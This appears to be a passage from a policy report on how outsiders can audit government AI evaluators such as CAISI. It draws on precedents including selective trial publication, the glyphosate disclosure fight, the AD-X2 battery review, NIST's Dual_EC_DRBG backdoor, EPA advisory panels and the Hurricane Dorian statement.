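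Suppose an evaluator tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds that four in each group readily help with cyberattacks. If it publishes only the Chinese results, every report will be accurate, but readers will wrongly conclude that only Chinese models are a problem.

In 2008, Turner and colleagues measured the effects of selective publication in medicine by comparing 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the versions in medical journals. The agency had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency's figure was 51%.

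CAISI's selection gives readers a lopsided picture, though its reasons may be innocent. The president's AI Action Plan told it to assess Chinese models, it can test models with public weights without a company's permission, and its agreements with American companies may limit what it can reveal. CAISI could correct the picture by publishing a numbered list of every evaluation it starts, with the date, the developer's country, and whether it released a report. It could leave out the names of unreleased models.

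### The European fight over glyphosate

European regulators have dealt with a similar problem over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

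The two agencies had looked at different evidence. IARC used only publicly available data, while EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get glyphosate approved. IARC considered the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals too, while EFSA's conclusion covered only glyphosate itself.

IARC and EFSA also read some of the same evidence differently. In a 1983 mouse study, researchers found kidney tumours in 1 of 49 untreated mice, 0 of 49 on a low dose, 1 of 50 on a medium dose and 3 of 50 on a high dose. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. For these results, the probability that chance alone would produce a trend this strong is about 3%. When only the high-dose and untreated mice are compared, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large is about 32%. IARC gave weight to trends like this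 one. EFSA relied more on comparisons between pairs of groups, and also objected that the extra tumours appeared at very high doses and not consistently across studies.

Outsiders couldn't properly judge EFSA's side, because manufacturers claimed the studies were trade secrets. Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner, requested two studies that regulators had used to set a safe daily intake. Four members of the European Parliament requested the cancer studies, and in 2016 EFSA gave them tables of raw data but withheld the descriptions of the methods and the companies' discussion of the results.

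In March 2019, the EU's General Court ruled against EFSA in both cases. EU law presumes that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighs commercial interests. EFSA argued that the studies were not about emissions. The court replied that farmers release glyphosate into the environment by spraying it, and that the public is entitled to know what those emissions do.

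Researchers could then check the studies. In 2021, Knasmüller and Nersesyan of the Medical University of Vienna reviewed 53 company studies of whether glyphosate damages DNA. They judged only two reliable, 17 partly reliable and 34 unreliable. A campaign group had commissioned the review, so it wasn't neutral, but regulators and companies could now answer it point by point. Publication didn't settle the dispute. In 2023, EFSA again found no critical concern and the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years, while IARC has kept its classification.

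Over a million Europeans signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for more open science. The EU responded with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. Early in its assessment of an application, EFSA now publishes the studies the company submitted and asks the public whether other evidence exists. Companies can still keep some information confidential, such as manufacturing processes, business links and parts of a product's recipe, unless it is essential to judging safety. EFSA also withholds the names of people who carry out animal tests.

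The regulation also addresses selective release by requiring a company to notify EFSA of a study before it begins. EFSA can delay or reject an application if the company, without a good reason, fails to do so or leaves out the study's results. In 2023, Mie and Rudén reported that companies had released studies selectively, giving American regulators 35 studies of whether pesticides harm developing brains but withholding nine of them from European regulators.

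AI evaluators could copy the advance notice more easily than the full publication, because a secret AI test, unlike a study of weedkiller in mice, may become useless once people read it.

### Tools for outsiders

Freedom-of-information requests work best for records that aren't themselves secret. Tweedale won, but his case took more than four years, which is far too long to wait for a finding about an AI model. Protect Democracy has received little of substance so far. The refusal was still useful, because in a lawsuit the government usually has to list the records it is withholding. The public learned the framework's title, length and date from that list. An auditor should ask for similarly modest things, such as the number of evaluations CAISI has finished, the dates of draft reports, and emails about whether to release them.

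The US Information Quality Act lets people affected by government information ask the agency to correct it. The agency decides the request itself and usually allows an internal appeal. Requests occasionally succeed. In 2005, the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted that it had used faulty science about the habitat of the Florida panther, after one of its own biologists and a group for government whistleblowers complained. But agencies reject most requests, and the courts have given little help. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that the act gave the salt industry no legal right to have government claims about salt and blood pressure corrected.

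The act also can't make an agency publish something it has withheld. It is suited to correcting small, definite errors, such as the doubtful standard error for DeepSeek's score on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI would have to fix the number or explain it, and either response would help an auditor.

Registering a test in advance makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, two did. Other changes may explain part of the drop, but registration probably contributed by stopping researchers from picking whichever outcome looked best.

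Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly. When AISI writes down its plans before a test, it could deposit them with an outside body. STREAM gives credit for such deposits, so an evaluator wouldn't have to make a sensitive plan public.

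Sealed records can prove what someone knew at a certain time without revealing it immediately. The French Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed envelopes for this purpose. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier, sent one from the front in February 1940 and died that June. When the academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated important parts of the modern theory of random processes.

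An evaluator can do the same with a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. It publishes the code on the day of the finding and the file a year or two later. It should add random text to the file before calculating the code. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short prediction and check the guess against the code.

Sealed records have worked well for settling who discovered something first, but they have much less of a history of holding governments to account. An evaluator could seal several contradictory predictions and open only the one that came true, or never open any. To prevent this, an outside body should number the records, keep copies and open them on a date fixed in advance. If an evaluator had sealed its conclusions about unreleased American models this way, outsiders could eventually compare those conclusions with what it chose to publish about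 Chinese models.

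## Review by independent expert panels

An evaluator that can't publish its evidence can still show it to outside experts and publish their opinion. Readers then have to trust the experts instead of the evaluator, so an auditor should check how the panel was formed before relying on its conclusions.

### Five choices that shape a review

Whoever commissions a panel's review chooses the question it answers. For example, a panel might review an evaluator's finding that a model can't help beginners make a biological weapon. If the panel is asked whether staff followed their procedures, it may rightly answer yes, even if the procedures tested the wrong skill.

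The choice of members can decide a panel's conclusion. An evaluator that picks its own reviewers can choose people who already agree with it, and a minister who dislikes the evaluator's finding can choose people who disagree with it. The panel also needs to see the AI system's answers and how they were graded. If it gets only the final report, it can check the reasoning but can't find a wrongly graded answer.

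It also matters whether the panel's report is published and whether the evaluator has to respond to it. If the report is private, the evaluator can quote only the favourable parts. Even if the report is published, the evaluator can ignore its findings unless it has to respond to them.

### The AD-X2 dispute

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, went through a review in 1953. Jess Ritchie, a businessman from Oakland, California, sold AD-X2, a powder that he said could revive dead car batteries. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's history of the dispute, the Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. AD-X2 consisted mainly of Epsom and Glauber's salts (magnesium and sodium sulfate), like many of the additives that had failed. Ritchie complained that the Bureau had condemned his product without testing it.

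The Bureau tested AD-X2 in 1949 and 1950 and found no benefit. It then broke with its usual practice and let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that opposed misleading advertising, name the product in a bulletin. The group sent out 50,000 copies. The Bureau published its detailed results in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 over the year. His distributors complained to their senators, 28 of whom wrote to the Bureau.

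Many customers said AD-X2 worked, and they may have been sincere. When a discharged battery stands unused, hard crystals of lead sulfate grow on its plates. Slow charging can often revive the battery without any additive, and Ritchie told customers to charge slowly. Someone who added the powder and followed his instructions might see the battery recover and credit the powder. Only a comparison with untreated batteries could show whether the powder had helped.

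In 1952 the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, ran such a comparison using a procedure Ritchie had proposed. Staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. Experts, including some of Ritchie's people, then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result, saying the Bureau had changed his rule for replacing acid with water. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to the change, but they had not put it in writing. An evaluator that agrees on a test with a developer should get every change to it signed.

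Meanwhile, staff of the Senate's small business committee had asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests, but people who favoured Ritchie controlled the announcement of the results. In December the staff issued a press release in which a chemist who had advised Ritchie said that MIT's results gave "complete support" to the maker's claims. The release left out a comment by an MIT scientist who couldn't connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. When the Bureau repeated the work, it confirmed only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated batteries produced smaller bubbles when the acid was very weak.

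Sinclair Weeks became commerce secretary in January 1953, and on 24 March his assistant secretary told Allen Astin, director of the National Bureau of Standards, to resign. A week later Weeks told senators that the Bureau was not "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". He also withdrew its publications on battery additives. The Bureau's *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), finished that April, carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it. Scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, according to NIST.

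Weeks then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work. Its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organize a review unless Astin stayed on for the time being, and Weeks gave in a day before Astin was due to leave. Bronk could insist because Weeks needed the Academy's reputation behind the review. A panel has its best chance to demand fair terms before it accepts the job.

The Academy's committee included two leading statisticians, which was appropriate because the dispute was about proper comparisons. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported the committee's verdict that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and AD-X2 was "without merit". Bronk was not entirely neutral, because he also belonged to the Bureau's Visiting Committee, which had unanimously urged Weeks to keep Astin. But later evidence supported the verdict. At the reviewers' request, the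 Bureau had added a battery additive to three of the six cells in its own power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. This is a very large difference, though six cells is a small sample.

APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) says that Weeks had agreed to give the Academy the final word. The Academy more or less had the final word on the chemistry. But Weeks reinstated Astin in August, two months before the committee reported, and the Post Office cancelled a fraud order against Ritchie at about the same time. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie in 1956, after an examiner found that the testimony of satisfied users balanced the scientific evidence.

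A second committee, which reviewed the Bureau's work as a whole, changed much more. On its advice, the government moved 2,000 of the Bureau's weapons staff to the military. The committee also recommended that the commerce secretary share responsibility for policy on product tests. Although the Bureau had been right about AD-X2, it eventually gave up testing commercial products, the work that had led to the dispute.

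### NIST's cryptography review

Sixty years later, NIST needed a review because it had trusted another agency too much. In 2006 it had published a standard for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which protects American communications and also breaks other people's codes.

The method uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. At each step the generator takes a secret number r, outputs most of the first coordinate of the point rQ, and uses rP to make its next secret. Suppose somebody chose the points so as to know a number e for which P = eQ. That person can reconstruct rQ from the output and calculate:

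e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

This reveals the next secret and therefore everything the generator will produce from then on. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, so the attacker must try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

The NSA supplied P and Q without showing how it had chosen them. NIST learned of the danger in 2005, while helping to write an earlier industry standard. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed it out publicly, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recounts. NIST still kept the method until September 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. It then advised people to stop using Dual_EC.

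In early 2014 NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), the agency's standing panel of outside advisers, to arrange a review of NIST's processes. VCAT chose seven experts with help from NIST staff. VCAT (2014) had said the aim was to "validate" the processes, which is not a neutral aim. The experts could not examine the NSA's processes, and nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting. They also had to wait for the NSA to clear its correspondence with NIST, and one of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, wrote his report before some of the documents arrived.

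The law on federal advisory committees prevented the seven experts from writing a joint report, so each wrote their own. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which includes the individual reports, refers in its main text to "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses". Felten was blunter, judging it "highly likely" that the NSA had put a back door in Dual_EC. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST had probably been too hard on itself. Writing separately was useful because a joint report might have left out both opinions.

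Felten explained that NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time and had deferred to the NSA. NIST had asked whether it believed there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to accept a method that could have one. Felten recommended removing Dual_EC and hiring more experts. He thought NIST should have chosen new points in public if it was going to keep the method. VCAT added that NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice.

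VCAT also asked NIST to respond to every expert's recommendations (minutes in NIST, 2014), and NIST (2015) is the formal reply. NIST published the revised standard, without Dual_EC, in June 2015. The review was only partly responsible for the removal, because NIST had turned against the method before the review began. An attack disclosed in December 2015 confirmed that the design was dangerous. Juniper Networks reported that intruders had altered its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own.

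More independence also costs money. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that VCAT's chairman called it "mission impossible" for NIST to meet all the cybersecurity recommendations with its resources. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, would have the same difficulty if a panel told it to check the NSA's judgments about AI.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

The reviewers looked at another set of unexplained numbers from the NSA, the seeds it had used to generate some of the elliptic curves recommended in NIST's standard for digital signatures. A program scrambles each seed, and the result determines the curve, so the NSA could not directly choose the curve it wanted. But if one in a million apparently sound curves had a weakness known only to the NSA, it could have found such a curve by trying about a million seeds.

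NIST had confirmed that the elliptic curves came from the seeds, but it didn't know how many seeds the NSA had tried. Felten found no evidence of a back door but couldn't rule one out. The NSA's Jerry Solinas remembered making the seeds from a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise, but had forgotten the exact words. Schneier (2023) stressed in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that these seeds were separate from the numbers in Dual_EC.

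Twelve years after the review, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds were derived from the clock time. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) explains that in 1997–98 somebody had started an ordinary random number generator with the current time and tried its output as seeds. Valsorda, who had announced the bounty, rewrote the method to check the claim.

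The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as appeared in the standards, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. In principle, the NSA could also have searched for a convenient starting time, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. But some starting times produced several curves, which would have made such a search much harder, so the innocent explanation is far more likely.

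The panel therefore faced two sets of unexplained numbers from the same agency, one probably malicious and the other ordinary, and couldn't tell from the documents which was which. Felten recommended removing Dual_EC and generating new curves in a public process, which was good advice whatever the NSA had done. An AI evaluator that picks test questions at random should keep the program and its starting number, because even an honest employee may misremember how the questions were picked.

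### Standing panels and who sits on them

A standing panel can start work sooner than a new one and already knows the agency, but the government it advises can often replace its members. The EPA has a Science Advisory Board, created by Congress in 1978, and a seven-member committee on air quality. In 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised their independence. The ban excluded many academics but not people paid by the companies the EPA regulates. A federal court overturned it in 2020.

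In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed every member of both panels and invited them to reapply. The Trump administration again dismissed every member in January 2025. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that hundreds of federal science advisers have been dismissed since President Trump took office.

A panel's membership can greatly affect its advice, as it did for fine particles, the pollutant in the Six Cities dispute. The limits are annual averages in micrograms per cubic metre.

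| Year | Who gave the advice | Advice | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The air-quality committee | Cut the limit from 15 to 13–14 | Kept 15 |
| 2019 | The committee, with members chosen under Trump | Divided | Kept 12 |
| 2019 | Specialists whose panel the EPA had disbanded, meeting on their own | Cut it to 8–10 | None |
| 2022 | The committee, with members chosen under Biden | Cut it to 8–10 (majority) | Cut it to 9 in 2024 |

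New studies came out between 2019 and 2022, so the change of members doesn't explain everything. But the disbanded specialists had reached the same range three years earlier.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain any important departure from its committee's advice, so when the EPA rejected that advice in 2006, a federal appeals court could review its reasons. In 2009 the court found the explanation inadequate and told the EPA to reconsider, and in 2012 the EPA cut the limit to 12.

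Criticism from the Science Advisory Board has also led the EPA to remove a conclusion. In a 2015 draft on fracking, which releases oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid, the EPA wrote that it had found no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. The board replied that the EPA had not supported this with numbers, although a few members thought the sentence was accurate. The EPA dropped the sentence from the final report in December 2016, saying the data were too patchy for a national estimate.

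Agencies also arrange reviews of individual reports. Since December 2004, rules from the White House budget office have required peer review of scientific information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions. For the most important assessments, agencies must normally use outside reviewers, publish their names and comments, and reply in writing. An early draft of the rules counted agency grants against a reviewer, much as Pruitt's ban later did. The final version generally allows reviewers who won their grants in open competition, because such grants give the agency little control over the scientist.

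The rules exempt national security work that needs secrecy or speed, which probably covers the NSA's classified tests. The exemption seems less likely to cover a report that CAISI publishes on its website. An auditor should ask whether CAISI treated its DeepSeek report as influential, and who reviewed it.

The 2010 review of the UN climate panel, the IPCC, shows the limits of asking an expert panel about procedure. In 2007 the IPCC had wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the error came to light, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's twelve-member panel found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The panel also found that some authors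 had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. The InterAcademy Council had reviewed the IPCC's procedures but had not checked the climate science. A Dutch government agency had separately checked the IPCC's conclusions about particular regions, and found some mistakes but none that undermined the main conclusions. An AI evaluator would need both kinds of review, because good procedures don't guarantee correct findings.

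These are all well-known cases, so they show that outside review can change a conclusion but not how often it does.

### Panels for AI evaluators

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts chosen by the European Commission. They must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert without being asked. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

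The panel is less suited to checking the AI Office itself, because it advises the office and helps develop its tests. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. Experts who helped write or run a test should not later judge it. With 60 members, the panel could set some aside to review the others' work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the standard for "covered frontier models" and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These non-profit organizations work for the government under long-term contracts, have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

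The proposal would let competent outsiders find a broken test or a badly chosen threshold. But the assessors would be independent only of the companies, not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The NSA sponsors one candidate, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Another candidate, the Software Engineering Institute, belongs to Carnegie Mellon University, which built ExploitBench, so the institute should not assess any process that uses that test. It would be better if the National Academies chose the assessors, as the Academy chose the AD-X2 committee, and if the assessors published an unclassified summary.

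A close precedent is the review of Skipjack, a secret encryption method that the NSA designed for the Clipper chip. The chip would have let officials with legal authority unlock encrypted phone calls. The government invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack, and in July 1993 they reported that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut to break it. Many critics still distrusted the method because they couldn't study it themselves.

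The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and researchers soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. Nobody has published a practical way to break the full version, so the panel's conclusion has held up. But in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a way to use the chip while defeating the feature that gave officials access to encrypted messages. The panel's report didn't cover this flaw because it dealt only with the encryption method. A panel that checks the NSA's AI benchmarks should therefore also look at how officials use the scores.

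The government can also stop funding a panel that resists its pressure. JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances, began advising the US government in 1960 and chose its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pressed it to accept three candidates. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped funding it, though another Pentagon office took over the funding. An AI panel would be less vulnerable to such pressure if Congress gave it several years' funding.

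Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for batteries. The reviews of AD-X2, NIST's cryptography and the IPCC each took about five or six months, but the executive order gives the government at most 30 days of early access to a model. A panel can't review every finding that quickly. It could review the tests and thresholds once a year and keep two or three members ready to examine an urgent or disputed finding. Security clearances can take months, so the government should clear more people than the panel needs.

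Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the best-qualified people work for AI developers, own their shares or might want jobs there. The 2014 cryptography panel included executives from Google and Microsoft, which was reasonable because the subject was a standard the whole industry used. CAISI now has agreements to test both companies' models, so Google and Microsoft staff should not vote on findings about their own models or their competitors'. They could still answer technical questions and publish their comments, as the original researchers did in the Six Cities reanalysis.

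## Detecting political and commercial pressure

Expert reviewers can judge whether the evidence supports a finding, but they may not notice that somebody pressured the people who wrote it. Without publishing anything false, an evaluator under pressure can skip a test, soften a sentence, or delay a report until after the decision it might have affected. To detect this, an auditor needs drafts, dates and emails more than test scores.

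### Where pressure enters

| Point of entry | Trace that pressure leaves | Innocent explanation for the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| What gets tested | Staff drop a planned test after a call from an official or a company | The model changed, or time ran out |
| Thresholds | The score that counts as dangerous moves after the results arrive | The first threshold contained a mistake |
| Wording | "Can" in the draft becomes "might" in the report | A reviewer thought the evidence was weak |
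| Timing | An unwelcome finding comes out after the model's release | Security checks took longer than usual |
| Clearance | An official with no technical role has to approve one particular report | That report raised a legal problem |
| Budget | Funding falls after an unwelcome finding | The whole department is making cuts |
| Appointments | A director leaves soon after a dispute | The director had personal reasons, or got a better job |

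None of these traces proves much by itself. How much weight one deserves depends on how much more often it appears with pressure than without:

odds of pressure after seeing the trace = odds before × (chance of the trace with pressure / chance of the trace without it)

Suppose one report in ten comes under pressure, or odds of 1 to 9. If softened wording appears in 60% of pressured reports and 30% of the others, finding it raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. Suppose the auditor instead finds an email in which an official with no scientific training overrules a scientist's objection. If such emails exist for 40% of pressured reports and 2% of the others, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. These percentages are invented, but they show why one email can matter more than several suspicious edits. An auditor can multiply the ratios for several signs of pressure only if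 the signs are independent. Often they aren't, since extra review can both delay a report and soften its wording.

Delays are easier to test. Suppose an evaluator has cleared ten reports, and the five that were unwelcome to the government took the longest. If clearance times were unrelated to content, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. But the unwelcome reports might have taken longer for another reason, such as covering unreleased models, which need more security checks, so the auditor should compare reports of similar sensitivity.

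The best single record for detecting pressure is a complete set of drafts, with the date, editor and reason for each substantive change. AISI already writes down its tests and expected headline claims before a model arrives. An auditor could compare that plan with the final report and find dropped tests and changed thresholds in an afternoon.

### Hurricane Dorian

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has pressured its scientists before. In 1953 it told the head of what is now NIST to resign over AD-X2, a battery additive. In 2019 it pressed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to criticize its own National Weather Service forecasters.

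On the morning of 1 September 2019, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated" by Hurricane Dorian. Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's Birmingham office tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet. They were answering worried residents, and four of the six phone calls they received that morning came before he posted it.

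On 4 September, the president displayed a NOAA map that somebody had altered with a marker. The next day Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to ask for "a correction or an explanation or both". Ross and his chief of staff, Michael Walsh, were travelling abroad, so a group met at Commerce headquarters and consulted them by phone. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Roberts, its communications director, were the only people from NOAA who stayed in the room for most of the meeting. David Dewhirst, a Commerce lawyer, typed the text on his iPad.

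NOAA issued an unsigned statement on 6 September criticizing the Birmingham tweet for being worded "in absolute terms that were inconsistent with probabilities from the best forecast products".

This criticism was arguably accurate, because NOAA's map for 1 September gave a small part of Alabama a 5–10% chance of winds above 39 miles an hour, and the Birmingham office had ruled out any impact. But the chance was falling, and the office usually issues a weather watch only when the chance is about 30–40%. Jacobs, an atmospheric scientist, called the objection "splitting hairs over a technicality". An auditor who checked only whether the statement was true might have found nothing wrong with it.

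Jacobs and Roberts testified that they had objected to the sentence about Birmingham and that others had overruled them. Commerce officials didn't recall any objection. Dewhirst had saved no earlier drafts, so the inspector general could not check the accounts against them. Phone records were more useful. Dewhirst remembered "a phone call or two" with the travelling team that morning, but the records show 11 calls between his phone and Walsh's in about 19 hours, totalling 81 minutes.

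The inspector general found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire staff. Jacobs still "definitely felt like our jobs were on the line", and the inspector general thought this a reasonable conclusion because the request came from the White House. Jacobs considered resigning or refusing, but he thought Commerce would then put out something worse, so he stayed and tried to soften the text. A scientist at an AI evaluator might make the same choice in good faith. An auditor should ask staff whether anyone gave them an order and what they thought would happen if they refused.

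### What the inquiries found

NOAA received four complaints and asked an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. Its panel concluded that NOAA's "sharpiegate" statement was "not based on science" and that senior Commerce officials appeared to have largely driven it, according to The Hill's *Report finds NOAA ‘sharpiegate’ statement ‘not based on science’ but political influence*.

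In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) accepted on NOAA's behalf the panel's findings that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the agency's scientific-integrity policy by leaving the Birmingham forecasters out of the drafting and by issuing the statement in NOAA's name. The panel cleared NOAA's leaders of a third charge, improperly restricting what scientists could tell the press. The policy applied only to NOAA staff, so the panel could not interview several people who were heavily involved or make findings against them. The inquiry therefore blamed only Jacobs and Roberts, who had both twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham.

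The inspector general, who could examine the whole department, held Walsh and Dewhirst largely responsible for a "flawed process". CNN (2020) reported Walsh's reply that the evidence did not support these conclusions at all. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), the inspector general also accused the department of obstructing publication of the full report, which the department denied.

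The consequences for those involved were mild. Jacobs denied breaking the policy, and NOAA's acting chief scientist regretted that nobody had recommended a penalty for him, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Senate confirmed Jacobs as NOAA's permanent head in October 2025 (Eos' *Sharpiegate Scientist Takes the Helm at NOAA*). He had told senators that he would not approve inaccurate statements under political pressure (The Hill's *‘Sharpiegate’ meteorologist confirmed as NOAA chief*). That promise might not have stopped the 2019 statement, because the statement's criticism of Birmingham was arguably accurate.

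In July 2025, between Jacobs's hearing and the vote, NOAA put Volz on leave, along with a lawyer who had also worked on the Dorian investigation. NOAA said the reasons were unrelated to the case. That may be true, but other officials who have to judge a superior's conduct have probably noticed.

### Scientific-integrity policies before and after 2025

A scientific-integrity policy is an agency's internal rules for protecting its research from misconduct and interference. It can give scientists the right to see a document before the agency uses their work in it, and a place to file complaints. It also gives managers a reason to refuse improper requests. But an agency's policy doesn't bind the White House, and in the Dorian case it didn't bind the agency's parent department either.

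Agencies strengthened their policies after Dorian. NOAA's later policy counts interference as scientific misconduct, alongside fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (CSLDF, 2024). NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) bans political interference in the design, conduct and reporting of research. It also requires timely clearance and forbids "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression". These rules would have covered much of what critics fear at CAISI.

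President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, required agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, until they wrote new ones. They also had to review the policies they had adopted under President Biden, and revise or rescind them where necessary. At NIST, the order meant going back from the 2024 policy to *Scientific Integrity* (2019), which covers employees and associates engaged in scientific work. The 2024 policy had explicitly included political appointees.

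The order defines scientific misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which is the traditional federal definition. NIST used the same definition in 2024 but also had a separate ban on interference. The order puts a senior appointee, chosen by the agency head, in charge of complaints. For national security work, the agency head (in CAISI's case, the commerce secretary) alone decides whether the order applies.

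The Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences objected that the executive order on "gold standard science" did nothing to prevent political interference before a finding comes out (FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025)). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* notes that neither the order nor the guidance on carrying it out contains the word "independent".

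The order's supporters have some good arguments too. The order requires agencies to communicate uncertainty, use unbiased peer review and protect employees from attempts to exclude alternative scientific opinions. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation told AIP that scientific culture has to change to solve the problems with reproducibility. The order also criticizes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for accepting a teachers' union's edits to its advice on reopening schools under President Biden. Unions and companies, as well as ministers, can put pressure on wording, whichever party is in power.

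CAISI is now also subject to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), a department-wide order that took effect on 19 August 2026. Volz recommended a department-wide policy in 2020, but in March 2024 NIST's list of related rules still gave the policy's number as "TBD". The department had a policy by 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump returned to office, and the 2026 order replaced it.

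The new order would have helped in one respect in 2019, by covering Walsh. It applies to political appointees throughout the department, and complaints about people who work directly for the secretary go to the inspector general. But it doesn't mention political interference, although the U.S. Department of Justice kept a definition of inappropriate influence in a policy written to follow the same presidential order.

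In other cases, the department's integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, picks the five investigators and makes the final decision. The time limits for the initial review, investigation, report and decision add up to 171 days, and by then a finding about an AI model may no longer matter. Agencies within the department can keep their own procedures if these don't conflict with the order, so an auditor should ask which version of NIST's policy applies to CAISI today.

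Inspectors general keep their jobs only as long as the president allows. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### CAISI's directors and the White House

CAISI had two directors in 2026, and neither lasted long. The first, Collin Burns, lost the job within days of his appointment in April. The Ukrainian report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) says anonymous sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance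 and autonomous weapons.

A director's past employment at Anthropic is a legitimate concern because CAISI tests the company's models. But ethics officials usually deal with this by making new staff sell their shares and stay out of decisions about the company. An auditor should ask whether anyone offered Burns such terms, and whether CAISI treats people from other AI companies the same way.

CAISI's second director, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's science office during President Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, leaving CAISI without a permanent head (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026) notes in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. The news came three days after CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report and three days before it published its Kimi K3 results,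 but no public evidence connects the resignation with either. NIST's head is now also CAISI's acting director.

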